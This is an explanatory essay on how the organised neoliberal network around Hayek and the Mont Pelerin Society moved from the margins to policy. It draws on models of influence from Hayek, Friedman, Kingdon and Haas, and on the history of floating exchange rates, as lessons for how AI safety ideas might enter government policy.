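# What the rise of organised neoliberalism teaches about how AI risk ideas enter policy

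## Who were the organised neoliberals, and why do people concerned with AI risk study them?

Historians of ideas use "neoliberalism" to mean an organised mid-twentieth-century effort to revive market liberalism. Its core was the Mont Pelerin Society, a discussion group of liberal scholars, businessmen and journalists that the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek founded in Switzerland in 1947. Members and their allies built think tanks, which applied their ideas to current policy and wrote for politicians, students and the press. In the 1940s they had little standing in their own professions, but by the early 1980s the British and American governments had adopted much of their programme. Since 2016, people who work on the risks of advanced AI have studied the network, partly to copy its methods and partly to avoid its mistakes.

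### From Paris in 1938 to the elections of 1979 and 1980

The Great Depression had turned opinion against laissez-faire, the doctrine that governments should leave markets alone. In August 1938 the French philosopher Louis Rougier gathered about two dozen intellectuals in Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. The participants in this Colloque Walter Lippmann wanted a "third way" between laissez-faire and socialism, which they called "neoliberalism", but the Second World War cut their work short.

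Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944. He argued that central economic planning leads to tyranny whatever the planners intend, and that fascism and socialism are both rooted in it. *Reader's Digest* printed a condensed version in April 1945, which took the argument far beyond the universities. But Alkire and Ritchie report in *Winning Ideas*, a 2007 Oxford working paper, that the book discredited Hayek among economists, who thought it both simplistic and wrong.

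In April 1947 Hayek and the Swiss business representative Albert Hunold brought scholars from Europe and the United States to a hotel at Mont Pelerin, where they founded the Mont Pelerin Society. The society's website counts 36 attendees, the historical survey *Marketing Marketization* counts 38, and The Daily Economy's *In the Beginning* counts 39. They declared that they would not create an orthodoxy, join a party or conduct propaganda. The Volker Fund, an American charity whose head admired *The Road to Serfdom*, supported the society, and when Hayek moved to the University of Chicago in 1950 the fund paid his salary.

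Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, read the *Reader's Digest* version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* and asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to reach teachers and writers first, advice based on a theory of influence he set out in a 1949 essay. Fisher made his money from factory-farmed chickens and used some of it to found the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London in 1955. He later founded what is now the Atlas Network, which has helped free-market think tanks start up around the world.

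For two decades the society achieved little. Its members described their task in those years as "saving the books". In 1971 the United States stopped converting dollars into gold, ending the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. From 1973 several rich countries suffered high inflation and high unemployment together, a combination that the prevailing Keynesian economics had not led governments to expect. Hayek shared the 1974 Nobel prize in economics with the Swedish social democrat Gunnar Myrdal, and Milton Friedman of Chicago won it in 1976. Margaret Thatcher took office in Britain in May 1979, and American voters elected Ronald Reagan in November 1980. How much the network contributed to this turn is still disputed.

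### What the members shared, and what they fought over

The society's 1947 Statement of Aims calls markets and competition superior to state direction. It also makes the state responsible for protecting individual rights, above all property, and for providing minimum standards by means "not inimical to the market". Critics who treat neoliberalism as a plan to abolish the state overlook these responsibilities. According to the historian Ben Jackson, many early members saw central planning, not the welfare state, as their enemy, and thought a free society needed substantial regulation and redistribution.

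The Mont Pelerin Society was a coalition of Chicago economists, American libertarians, Austrians around Ludwig von Mises, and Germans of the Freiburg school, who wanted a strong state to police competition. Their longest quarrel, which took up many annual meetings, was about money. All of them disliked the Bretton Woods system and its controls on capital, but Mises and Hayek wanted a return to gold, while Friedman, Fritz Machlup and Gottfried Haberler wanted currencies to float. The supporters of floating won in the 1960s, and only then began to campaign among central bankers and officials, with conferences and publications on both sides of the Atlantic. As late as 2006, a group of libertarians founded a rival society because they found Mont Pelerin too willing to compromise with "socialism".

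The picture of the organised neoliberals as a disciplined band of crusaders is therefore too simple. *Mountain Views*, a review in The Nation, credits the historian Angus Burgin with challenging it.

### Other uses of the word

Most people now hear "neoliberal" as an insult for almost any market-friendly policy. Scholars also apply it to the whole economic order since the 1970s, including policies that no member of the society helped shape. A more recent use began in the 2016 US Democratic primary, when Bernie Sanders's supporters called Hillary Clinton's policy-minded supporters neoliberals. Some of the Clinton supporters adopted the name and built an online movement that favours economic growth with a safety net.

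People mix up these uses of "neoliberal". In 2022 *EA should learn from the Neoliberal movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended learning from the online group's skill with social media and linked to an essay about Hayek and Friedman. Stefan Schubert, a researcher, replied that the word's several meanings were causing confusion. Alkire and Ritchie avoid the problem by writing "free-market", which is what the economists called themselves.

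### AI safety and effective altruism

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and organisations that work to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Some study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and others draft rules, tests and institutions for governments. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people in the field long played an "inside game", working at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, before some of them turned to protests and public campaigns. The field is no longer tiny. A single American policy fellowship drew 3,700 applicants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

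Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers and donors who compared charities by results, at first mainly in global health. Many members later came to prioritise the long-term future, a view known as longtermism, and therefore dangers that could end or cripple civilisation. Much of the AI safety field's money and staff came from this movement, and Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* credits the movement's worldwide chapters with giving the field an international base. The movement and the field are not identical, and outsiders object to parts of both. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that long-term risks matter but objects to focusing only on artificial general intelligence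 when existing models already need governing.

### Five tactics

The comparison began outside AI. Alkire and Ritchie wrote for supporters of the capability approach, which judges development by what people are able to do and be, and they wanted to know how economists who could not get tenure or publish in mainstream journals had come to dominate. They found five tactics:

1. The free-marketeers told a moral story. *The Road to Serfdom* makes few claims about efficiency and offers no blueprint. It describes the kind of society that planning produces and sets out principles for judging any economic arrangement.
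2. They aimed at people who pass ideas on, such as journalists, novelists and film-makers. Alkire and Ritchie call these people "second-hand traders"; Hayek's own phrase was "second-hand dealers in ideas". The paper's example of what such people can do is the television comedy *Yes, Minister*, which made the self-interest of civil servants a national joke.
3. They built intellectual communities with high standards: the Mont Pelerin Society, the Chicago economics department and the IEA.
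4. They paid for talent. The Volker Fund supported senior scholars whom American universities would not hire, ran small meetings, looked for promising students and published books that ordinary publishers refused.
5. They engaged with politics when the moment came, and "loitered with intent" until then. In Chile the officers who seized power in 1973 had no free-market plan. Economists trained through a long partnership between Chicago and the Catholic University in Chile did.

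Skill at recruiting rich interests to fund the work was common to all five. Friedman had played down the thinkers' part, saying that a rooster does not make the sun rise. Alkire and Ritchie reply that the sun would rise the same way if the rooster died in the night, whereas a theory that governments act on changes what happens next. That is a fair answer to the metaphor, but it does not settle how much the neoliberal thinkers mattered. The paper deliberately sets aside the economic and political context, so it can describe what the network did but not measure its effect.

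Its last pages raise a problem that the five tactics do not solve. People who promote an idea strategically tend to grow loyal to it, and Alkire and Ritchie could find no clear precedent for a movement that advanced its ideas and kept criticising them with equal energy. They returned to the case in a 2023 chapter that offers five strategies to followers of Pope Francis's "economics of Francesco".

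### Vaughan's lessons and warnings

Kerry Vaughan's essay *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (Vaughan 2016) brought the idea to effective altruists on 5 December 2016. Vaughan took most of the tactics from Alkire and Ritchie and added others, including having an enemy. The first three pieces of advice were to treat academic influence as a source of power, have the courage to describe a Utopia, and develop intellectual talent beyond the people whom existing organisations want to hire. Vaughan thought effective altruists already recruited well but had not yet dared to be Utopian.

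The three warnings, about luck, co-option and dogma, matter at least as much. On luck, Vaughan cites the historian Daniel Stedman Jones, who argues that the Labour Party might have recovered in the 1980s had it chosen the moderate Denis Healey as leader, or had the Falklands War not happened. On co-option, free-market theory holds that reckless lenders should bear their own losses, yet governments that professed the theory rescued banks, which benefited the constituency that had paid for the movement. On dogma, John Blundell, who ran the IEA, wrote that he would still be for freedom if prosperity came with socialism, so evidence about prosperity could not have changed his mind. Vaughan suspects that this kind of faith contributed to the financial deregulation before the 2008 crash, but doubts that any single policy agenda explains the crash.

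Some of the history in Vaughan's essay needs correcting. Vaughan places the high inflation under Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende, after the coup that removed him, but it came before. The essay credits the reformers with bringing down inflation and poverty but omits the crisis of 1982, to which, on one account that Alkire and Ritchie cite, the reformers' attachment to their doctrine may have contributed. Vaughan also says Hayek established the Chicago school of economics. The economics department would not have him, and he became professor of social and moral sciences, though he did help arrange the money that brought the economist Aaron Director to Chicago. Vaughan lists the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management among government bailouts, but the money came from private banks, with the Federal Reserve as broker. Vaughan also credits the German sociologist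 Alexander Rüstow with coining "neoliberal" in 1938, but Rüstow more probably popularised a word already in occasional use.

### Eight young fields

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, learned of the case through early discussion of Vaughan's essay. The funder, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, became the largest backer of AI safety. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined how donors had helped young fields grow. He chose cases largely because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016, and for the quality of the available histories. An April 2017 summary, *New Report on Early Field Growth*, lists eight cases.

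| Field | Who paid | Muehlhauser's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and a federal agency; perhaps $10–20 million up to 1980 | Newcomers took over medical ethics because American doctors had neglected it |
| Cryonics | Largely philanthropists | Slow growth and a feud with cryobiologists |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Largely philanthropists | Slow growth and a feud with chemists |
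| Neoliberalism | A small network of large funders, many of them in business | A decades-long strategy succeeded, but may not transfer |
| Conservative legal movement | A few foundations, and companies | Funders criticised their own strategy, changed it and then succeeded |
| American geriatrics | Chiefly the John A. Hartford Foundation, with $451 million by 2012 | The natural things to fund mostly worked |
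| American environmentalism | Many small donors, with early foundation grants | Growth owed much to accident and little to a central strategy |
| Animal advocacy | Members and small donors | Grew without offering its funders any material gain |

His main conclusion is that donors have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, and that these often work. Fields otherwise differ a great deal in who funds them, how actively the funders steer, and how much growth comes from outside events.

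Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are useful exceptions. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope of reviving them later. About 250 people had undergone it when Muehlhauser wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. In both fields, advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields. The scientists retaliated. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, kept them out of professional societies and threatened to boycott their only supplier of storage vessels. When George W. Bush signed a law authorising federal nanotechnology research in 2003, the money went to more conventional chemistry and materials science, and Drexler was largely left out. Muehlhauser acknowledges that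 these fields may instead have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, and he says his view of neoliberalism comes "from skimming these histories". He judged the usual story roughly right, but thought it understated the role of luck and, above all, big business. The largest reason for the movement's success may be that its policies benefited companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. If so, the same methods may work less well for a movement whose ideas don't benefit anyone so wealthy.

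### How much weight the comparison can bear

These works are less independent than they look. Muehlhauser found the case through Vaughan, Vaughan leaned on Alkire and Ritchie, and all of them but Muehlhauser drew heavily on *Waging the War of Ideas*, a collection of Blundell's essays published by the IEA itself. All of them saw the problem. Alkire and Ritchie warn that people on the political stage overrate their own parts, and Vaughan says that nearly all successful movements rewrite their history. Muehlhauser read more broadly and included hostile historians, so his doubts about business money are the best-grounded judgement in these works, even allowing for his skimming.

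The neoliberals are also a case we already know succeeded. To show that patient organisation brought them to power, historians would have to compare them with equally patient networks that lost, and they have barely started. *Marketing Marketization* describes in-depth research on the Mont Pelerin Society's influence as only just begun, and notes that there is no picture of the rival networks of Keynesian or ecological economists. Econlib's *Quinn Slobodian and Some Unlikely Admirers of the Mont Pelerin Society*, written by a sympathetic member, also casts doubt on the society's influence. It puts membership at around 400 in the 1980s and suggests that most journalists remained socialists even at the height of Thatcherism. The claim about journalists is an impression without figures behind it, but a member has little reason to understate the society's influence.

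Others have still tried to copy the neoliberals. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity, spent $60 million trying to replace neoliberalism using the neoliberals' own methods, and Resilience's *How the Neoliberals Won and What We Can Learn from Them* (2026) draws lessons for an ecological movement. No one seems to have reworked the comparison at length for AI in 2025 or 2026, but some writers make similar arguments. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, argues that advocates can keep their proposals available while politicians focus on other things. Politicians did so at the Paris summit of early 2025, where the American vice president said he had not come to talk about AI safety. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against waiting for an alarming incident, because a crisis changes policy only where someone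 has prepared for it. Friedman similarly said that economists' job was to have alternatives available when events forced a change.

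## How did Hayek think ideas reach policy?

Friedman's advice to keep alternatives available amended Hayek's older theory of influence. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek tried to explain how socialism had won over so many educated people, and what liberals, meaning people who favour free markets and limited government, could learn from its success. He conceded that intellectuals can't sway a vote when the public disagrees with them, but he thought their long-run power had probably never been greater.

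### From the scholar to the politician

Hayek drew his evidence from the history of socialism. He wrote that it had nowhere begun as a working-class movement; theorists had devised it, and intellectuals had spent a long time persuading workers to adopt it. In every country that moved towards socialism, he argued, socialist ideals had governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals for years before they governed politics. He dated this influence on intellectuals to the late nineteenth century in Germany, to about the First World War in England and France, and, more tentatively, to after 1945 in the United States.

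Hayek thought that scholars and original thinkers seldom reach the public directly. Their ideas pass through people he called "second-hand dealers in ideas", including journalists, teachers, ministers of religion, radio commentators, novelists and cartoonists. These dealers don't need special knowledge or even particular intelligence, but they can talk on many subjects and they hear of new ideas sooner than their audience does. Hayek also counted as dealers the scientists and doctors whom people trust outside their own fields, and scholars who go on to run universities or foundations.

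Hayek thought that intellectuals, whom he called "secondhand dealers in ideas", decide which facts and opinions reach everyone else and who looks like an authority. He believed that most economists had never favoured socialism or tariffs, but that the dealers had taken up the minority who did, so agreement among experts did not guarantee influence. He also thought that owners could not control what the dealers spread. In his view, capitalist newspapers and universities with reactionary boards had moved opinion towards socialism because their staff followed their own convictions.

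The dealers know too little about the subject to judge a new idea on its merits, so they judge it by whether it fits the picture of the world that they regard as modern. Their choices form the climate of opinion, the general assumptions by which they judge the next idea. Broad ideas therefore spread further than precise ones, and Hayek suspected that vagueness helps. His main example was the belief that conscious organisation always works better than processes nobody directs. People had watched engineers master nature and assumed that planners could do the same for society. A businessman who proves that one scheme will fail does not change that general belief.

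Politicians come last, and act within the climate of opinion that others have made. Hayek gave no timetable for this. He drew the tactical lesson that the left had understood the process and conservatives had not. Left-wing parties courted intellectuals, while conservatives appealed directly to individual voters and usually failed. Conservatives also dismissed socialist intellectuals as highbrow radicals, which drove the intellectuals further into opposition. Hayek thought that most of them held their views honestly, and that the abler and better-meaning an intellectual was, the more likely he was to be a socialist. He argued that this was partly because able people who are content with society have many careers open to them, whereas for the discontented an intellectual career is the most promising route to influence.

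One weakness of the theory is its definition of an intellectual. If everyone who passes on opinions counts as one, then by definition opinion can change only through intellectuals, and no evidence could count against the theory. It can be tested only if an investigator names the professions beforehand and tracks their views separately from the public's.

### The courage to be Utopian

Hayek thought that socialists, unlike liberals, had a picture of the society they wanted. After their great victories in the nineteenth century, liberals had turned to details, which bored intellectuals. As a result, public debate moved only toward socialism. Moderate people who assumed that the truth lies between the extremes would find almost any socialist proposal reasonable once somebody advocated a more extreme one.

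Hayek thought access to power made the liberals' problem worse. A liberal economist could influence current policy if the people in charge found him "practical" and "sensible". Long-range speculation would cost him that standing, so he avoided it and left the general argument to his opponents. Speculating would also make businessmen think him unsound, but relying on their support would discredit him with the intellectuals he needed to persuade.

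Hayek therefore called for a "liberal Utopia", a programme that ignored what seemed politically possible at the time and did not spare the powerful. He wanted thinkers to stick to principles and leave compromises to politicians. One reason was that free trade can excite people in a way that a "reasonable freedom of trade" cannot. The other was that those who had asked only for what seemed practicable kept finding that even this became impossible, because public opinion had moved and they had done nothing to guide it.

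He also warned against orthodoxy, because intellectuals need room to criticise and experiment, and a cause that judges them by their "soundness" will lose them. This warning is in tension with his first piece of advice, which is easier to remember. In a foreword to the 2015 edition of Blundell's *Waging the War of Ideas* (2001), Philip Booth of the IEA wrote that perhaps the most important lesson for advocates of liberty was not to compromise, though he added that they should follow theory and evidence.

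### Friedman's amendment

Friedman (1951), in *Neo-Liberalism and its Prospects*, still thought much as Hayek did. He drew on the English jurist A. V. Dicey, who held that legislators act on the philosophy they absorbed when young, so a change in opinion may take twenty years or more to change the law. Elections therefore mattered less than they seemed to. When Britain's Labour government chose to cut tobacco imports with a tax instead of rationing, Friedman expected believers in markets to applaud. But the Conservatives attacked the tax for rationing "by the purse", because both parties had absorbed the same assumptions.

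Friedman added that new ideas make little headway against a strong tide of opinion, and get their chance when the tide slackens. He believed that 1951 was such a moment. If he was right, opinion still changed slowly. No major American newspaper or news magazine reviewed his *Capitalism and Freedom* when it was published in 1962.

Milton Friedman gave a different account in his preface to the 1982 reissue of *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what governments then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the basic job of thinkers was to develop alternatives and keep them alive "until the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable".

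If Hayek was right, opinion-formers gradually change their minds, politicians of all parties follow, and the law shifts in the same direction with or without a crisis. If Friedman was right, a proposal can go unused for decades while most educated people reject it, and a government can then adopt it within months when a crisis comes. Hayek's theory therefore favours broad principles and patient persuasion of teachers and writers, while Friedman's favours specific proposals that a minister could use and requires few converts before the crisis.

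The economists Milton and Rose Friedman later combined the two accounts. In *The Tide in the Affairs of Men*, Friedman and Friedman (1989) argue that intellectual opinion shifts first, partly in response to events, and policy follows after a lag that can last decades. In their account, a crisis usually sets off the major change. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, but Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, until 1846. In the United States, the panic of 1837 bankrupted many state-run enterprises and discredited government business, as the Great Depression later discredited private business. The American Socialist Party won less than 1 per cent of the presidential vote in 1928, yet by the Friedmans' reckoning Congress and later governments had enacted almost every economic plank of its platform by 1980.

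This version is more plausible than the other two, but it is also harder to refute, because it fits a lag of any length and there is a crisis near almost any date. The Friedmans, for example, write that the Napoleonic Wars both delayed free trade and provided the crisis it needed.

### Kingdon's windows and Haas's experts

Two political scientists who were not writing about Hayek's network built models that make parts of this more precise. One of them, John Kingdon, studied how subjects get onto a government's agenda. His 1984 book describes three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists are developing, and politics, which includes the national mood. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that change gets onto the agenda when someone joins the streams during a short "policy window". Kingdon called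 the people who invest time and money in doing this policy entrepreneurs.

Proposals spend years in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup". The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces passages in which he describes researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and analysts circulating drafts, amending them after criticism and trying again, with only some ideas surviving. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, says the entrepreneurs then "lie in wait" with a solution until a suitable problem appears. Most windows close before anyone has used them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can work out options from scratch, so entrepreneurs need to have a solution ready.

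Kingdon's model is close to Friedman's, but a political change can open a policy window as well as a crisis, and specialists sort good proposals from bad, whereas Hayek thought generalists did this. In Kingdon's model, people also often promote a solution for reasons of their own and then look for a problem to attach it to, so the proposal that gets through the window may not solve the problem that opened it.

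Researchers have used the model widely and loosely. DeLeo and his colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 had abstracts that described applying it. Critics complain that researchers who do apply it use the same terms to mean different things.

Peter Haas was interested in how governments reach international agreements on technical subjects such as the ozone layer and whaling. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

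- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project

Officials facing uncertainty, often after a shock, turn to such a network to learn what is happening and where their own interests lie. Its members gain lasting influence by taking posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. Haas acknowledged that politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a choice they have already made. One contributor to the journal issue found that expert agreement shaped policy only in areas removed from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises most later research for looking narrowly at scientists and single cases.

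Haas wrote that experts in an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. By that test, Blundell belongs with the interest groups, because his case for freedom did not rest on evidence about prosperity. The Mont Pelerin campaigners for floating currencies look more like an epistemic community, since they offered officials a shared technical account of why fixed exchange rates failed.

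Kingdon's and Haas's models can work together. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) matches Kingdon's streams to distinct groups of actors, including Haas's epistemic communities.

### Did the intellectuals lead or follow?

Any of these accounts could describe a movement whose thinkers had no influence and merely changed their minds when everybody else did. The best-placed witnesses disagree about how much the thinkers mattered. Thatcher said of her own programme that "it started with ideas, with beliefs" (quoted in Henderson 2020, *The Spread of Free-Market Ideas in the 1980s*). In his 1982 preface, Friedman credited experience. He wrote that Russia and China had disappointed their admirers, Britain was in trouble, the Vietnam War had disillusioned intellectuals with government, and inflation and taxes were hurting everyone. In Reason's *Where Are We on the Road to Liberty?*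 he said that his books and Hayek's had played some role, but a smaller one than the facts. His account deserves some extra credence because he was playing down his own books, though he may still be wrong.

Friedman's favourite evidence is weak. Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly, and Reagan won in 1980 with, Friedman says, essentially the same programme. This shows that the message had not changed, but not whether events or persuasion over those sixteen years changed the result. His passing mention of a 1978 symposium on capitalism and democracy in the magazine *Commentary* is more useful. Only nine of the 25 contributors besides Friedman were sympathetic to his view, even after years of inflation and just two years before Reagan's victory. The sample is small, but it fits badly with a theory in which intellectuals convert first and voters later.

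Hayek's essay also contains evidence for the opposite reading. He attributed the appeal of planning to the success of engineering, so on his account intellectuals were generalising from what they had seen. He found that German students, who had never known a free society, were more enthusiastic about liberal principles than students in Western democracies, and he wondered whether people value freedom only after losing it.

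But people can explain the same event in different ways. Schwartz's *Ideas Matter* cites an example from the economist Dani Rodrik: after the recession of 2007–2010, new Keynesians called for more regulation and economists of the Austrian school blamed government intervention, with no clear way to decide between them. Schwartz also notes that the stagflation of the 1970s helped to finish off popular Keynesianism "at the hand of the 'monetarists'", who had a rival explanation. Events probably do more to determine when an old view loses influence, while the ideas in circulation do more to determine what replaces it.

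That guess can be tested. If ideas matter, the same shock should produce different policies in countries where different proposals were available. Haas recommended this kind of test, comparing places where a network was active with places where it was not, and the periods before and after it became active. He also wanted researchers to identify the options the network had closed off and to try rival explanations, such as imitation. The Friedmans note, for example, that Japan's rulers after 1867 adopted British economic policy with no commitment to the doctrine behind it.

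### Signs to look for

| Model | What we should see if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek: gradual conversion | Teachers, editors and commentators accept a general idea years before laws reflect it, and rival parties come to share it | Laws change while most opinion-formers remain hostile |
| Friedman: crisis and ready proposal | A written proposal predates the crisis, has little support, and then becomes policy quickly in recognisable form | The government improvises, or makes the change in calm times |
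| Kingdon: policy windows | The proposal is older than the problem used to justify it, and identifiable people join the two | Officials start from the problem and design a solution afresh |
| Haas: epistemic communities | Uncertain officials seek out the experts, and policy differs where no such experts are active | Officials choose first and find experts afterwards, or the same policy appears without them |

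Several of these signs can appear together, so dates matter more than anecdotes. An investigator needs to know when someone first wrote the proposal down, who agreed with it before the shock, and how closely the law resembles the draft. Failed movements need to be examined in the same way, because a ready proposal that no government adopted is also evidence. For example, Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* lists fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified, and by 1982 the United States had abolished one of them, the peacetime draft.

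## What turned thirty years of preparation into policy?

Floating exchange rates are the best-documented case of a policy that members of the Mont Pelerin Society wanted and later got. Friedman wrote his proposal in 1950, the system of fixed rates broke down between 1971 and 1973, and the American government has since released many of its papers and tapes. Those records suggest the network mattered less on 15 August 1971, when Nixon suspended the dollar's convertibility into gold, than in the two years afterwards.

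### How Bretton Woods worked

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a monetary system that would prevent a repeat of the 1930s. Truman (2017) describes its new features in *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System*. Governments fixed their exchange rates and needed approval from the new International Monetary Fund (IMF) to move them by more than 10 per cent in total. The IMF lent to countries in difficulty, and governments could restrict the movement of capital across borders. The United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce, and other members kept their currencies within 1 per cent of a set dollar price. Hardly anyone at the conference discussed floating, in which buyers and sellers set a currency's price. In *The Missing Bretton Woods Debate over Flexible Exchange Rates*, Irwin (2017) attributes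 this to agreement between the main negotiators, John Maynard Keynes for Britain and Harry Dexter White for the United States.

The dollar was the weak point. When Americans spent more abroad than they earned there, foreigners exchanged the surplus dollars for their own money. To stop the mark from rising, for example, the West German central bank had to create marks and buy the dollars. It could keep the dollars as reserves or ask Washington to exchange them for gold. As world trade grew, other countries needed more reserves, so they needed the American deficits to continue, but every extra dollar abroad was another claim on the same stock of gold.

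The Bretton Woods system depended on capital controls because of what economists call the policy trilemma. A government can have only two of three things: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital, and an interest rate that suits conditions at home. If investors can move money freely and trust the fixed exchange rate, they lend wherever interest is highest, and a central bank that sets a lower rate loses reserves until it raises its rate.

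### Gold or floating

The trilemma lay behind the society's long quarrel over money. Friedman complained in 1967 that capital controls were "congealing the blood of capitalism", and Hayek saw control of foreign exchange as the decisive step towards totalitarianism. But a government that removed the controls would have to give up either national monetary policy or a fixed exchange rate. Mises and his allies would have given up monetary policy and relied on a gold standard, under which a country that loses gold must let its money supply shrink and its wages and prices fall. They liked that politicians could not interfere. Friedman, Machlup and Haberler would have given up the fixed rate.

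Friedman published his 1950 memorandum as an essay in 1953. He argued that if a country's costs are too high, either thousands of wages and prices must fall or the exchange rate must. Changing the exchange rate is easier, he said, just as it is easier to move the clocks forward in summer than to persuade everybody to get up an hour earlier. Critics feared that speculators would make exchange rates unstable. He replied that speculators profit by buying low and selling high, which steadies prices, and that those who do the opposite lose their money. Central bankers, who dealt in these markets, did not believe him, and after 1973 currencies swung more than he had led people to expect.

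In *Capital’s Regime Change and the Neoliberal Monetary Debate* (Anastasi, Schmelzer and Rahtz, 2025), an interview about his book on the dispute, the historian Matthias Schmelzer explains the split partly by age. Members born before 1900 remembered the currency disasters of the early 1920s and tended to favour gold. Those born after 1910 grew up during the Depression, and almost all favoured floating. This pattern fits Mises, born in 1881, and Friedman, born in 1912. It does little to explain the positions of Haberler and Machlup, Austrians born in 1900 and 1902 who had lived through their country's inflation as young men.

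Hayek's own position is unclear. *Marketing Marketization* places him with Mises at the head of the pro-gold faction, but *Real and Pseudo Gold Standards*, by the economist David Glasner on Uneasy Money, counts him among the members who had dropped gold on practical grounds. Both may be right if Hayek had given up on gold but still preferred the fixed exchange rates he had defended in a 1937 book.

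In September 1961 Friedman tried to win over the undecided members with a paper he read to the society. It divided gold standards into real ones, in which people use gold as money, and "pseudo" ones, in which a government merely fixes the price of gold. He said the pseudo kind had done great harm to public faith in liberal principles. That left his listeners to choose between Mises's full gold standard and paper money with floating exchange rates. Glasner finds the distinction incoherent, because Friedman tended to call a gold standard pseudo whenever its managers made a mistake. It was still shrewd persuasion, because it removed the compromise that moderate members might have preferred.

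Floating exchange rates had little support outside the society at first. Schmelzer cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of economists favoured them in the early 1950s. By the end of the 1960s, he says, a clear majority wanted more flexible rates.

### Persuading the people in charge

In 1963 the US Treasury Secretary, Douglas Dillon, announced official studies of the monetary system. When asked why the studies included no academic economists, he said academics had had their chance and could not agree. Machlup responded by organising a study of why they disagreed. According to *Fritz Machlup and the Bellagio Group* (Connell, 2013), he recruited 32 economists from the main industrial countries and ran the group with William Fellner and Robert Triffin, who wanted an international body to hold countries' reserves. They met four times between December 1963 and June 1964, including once in Bellagio,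 Italy, which gave the group its name.

Supporters of four systems took turns as witnesses, and the other members cross-examined them. Every night, drafting committees wrote down the assumptions about the world that would make each system the right choice. The final report split the subject into three problems: how countries correct their deficits, how large the world's reserves should be, and how to prevent a sudden rush out of one reserve currency. The officials received it shortly before their own studies came out. Over the next 14 years the group held 15 more conferences, increasingly at officials' request.

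Several members opposed floating, and Machlup's procedure gave them a full hearing, so he was not running a front for the society. That hearing is probably why officials trusted the procedure. Triffin's testimony is valuable because he had wanted a different system, yet he said that Machlup's influence over economists had turned the tide towards flexible rates. All twenty members who answered a survey after the fourth conference preferred more flexibility, but for some this meant only that governments should change their fixed rates more often.

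Machlup and Haberler gave ground as well. By the late 1960s, more for practical than theoretical reasons, they were recommending a "crawling peg", in which a government moves its fixed exchange rate in small, frequent steps. Friedman kept asking for a free float. He and Haberler also organised symposiums for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In 1966 the University of Chicago invited nearly a hundred leaders from business, trade unions and universities to a conference where many economists argued for flexible rates. Friedman and Haberler also sat on a panel at a conference for academics and financial practitioners held by the Boston Fed, one of America's regional central banks, whose proceedings were published as *The International Adjustment Mechanism* (1970).

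The officials responsible for the dollar remained unconvinced by the case for flexible exchange rates. *Ideas, Interests, and the Transition to a Floating Exchange System* (Ki and Jeung, 2020) quotes Paul Volcker, who oversaw monetary affairs at Nixon's Treasury, saying in 1969 that academics were considering flexibility "and that is where it should stay".

### From Camp David to the float

*Marketing Marketization* claims that the floaters exerted their influence above all through expert and advisory posts under Nixon. They certainly had access. Haberler chaired the president-elect's task force on the balance of payments, whose report reached Nixon in January 1969 and warned that in practice foreigners could no longer convert their dollars into gold. Friedman advised informally, and George Shultz, his colleague from Chicago, was Nixon's budget director by 1970.

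The records suggest that Nixon's decision to suspend gold sales owed more to a currency crisis than to Friedman's ideas. According to the Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary*, the State Department's guide to its published Nixon documents, American officials assured the French in May 1970 that they were not advocating freely floating exchange rates. A year later dollars were pouring into Europe, and West Germany let the mark float. The US Treasury drew up a paper called "Contingency", which proposed suspending gold sales, restricting trade and withdrawing troops to force other governments into a bargain. White House tapes from 2 August 1971 show that the main architect of Nixon's package was John Connally, the Treasury Secretary, a former governor of Texas and not a follower of Friedman. Nixon's economic advisers settled the details in secret at Camp David on 13–15 August, without consulting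 the Secretary of State. Nixon then announced that he was suspending gold sales "temporarily".

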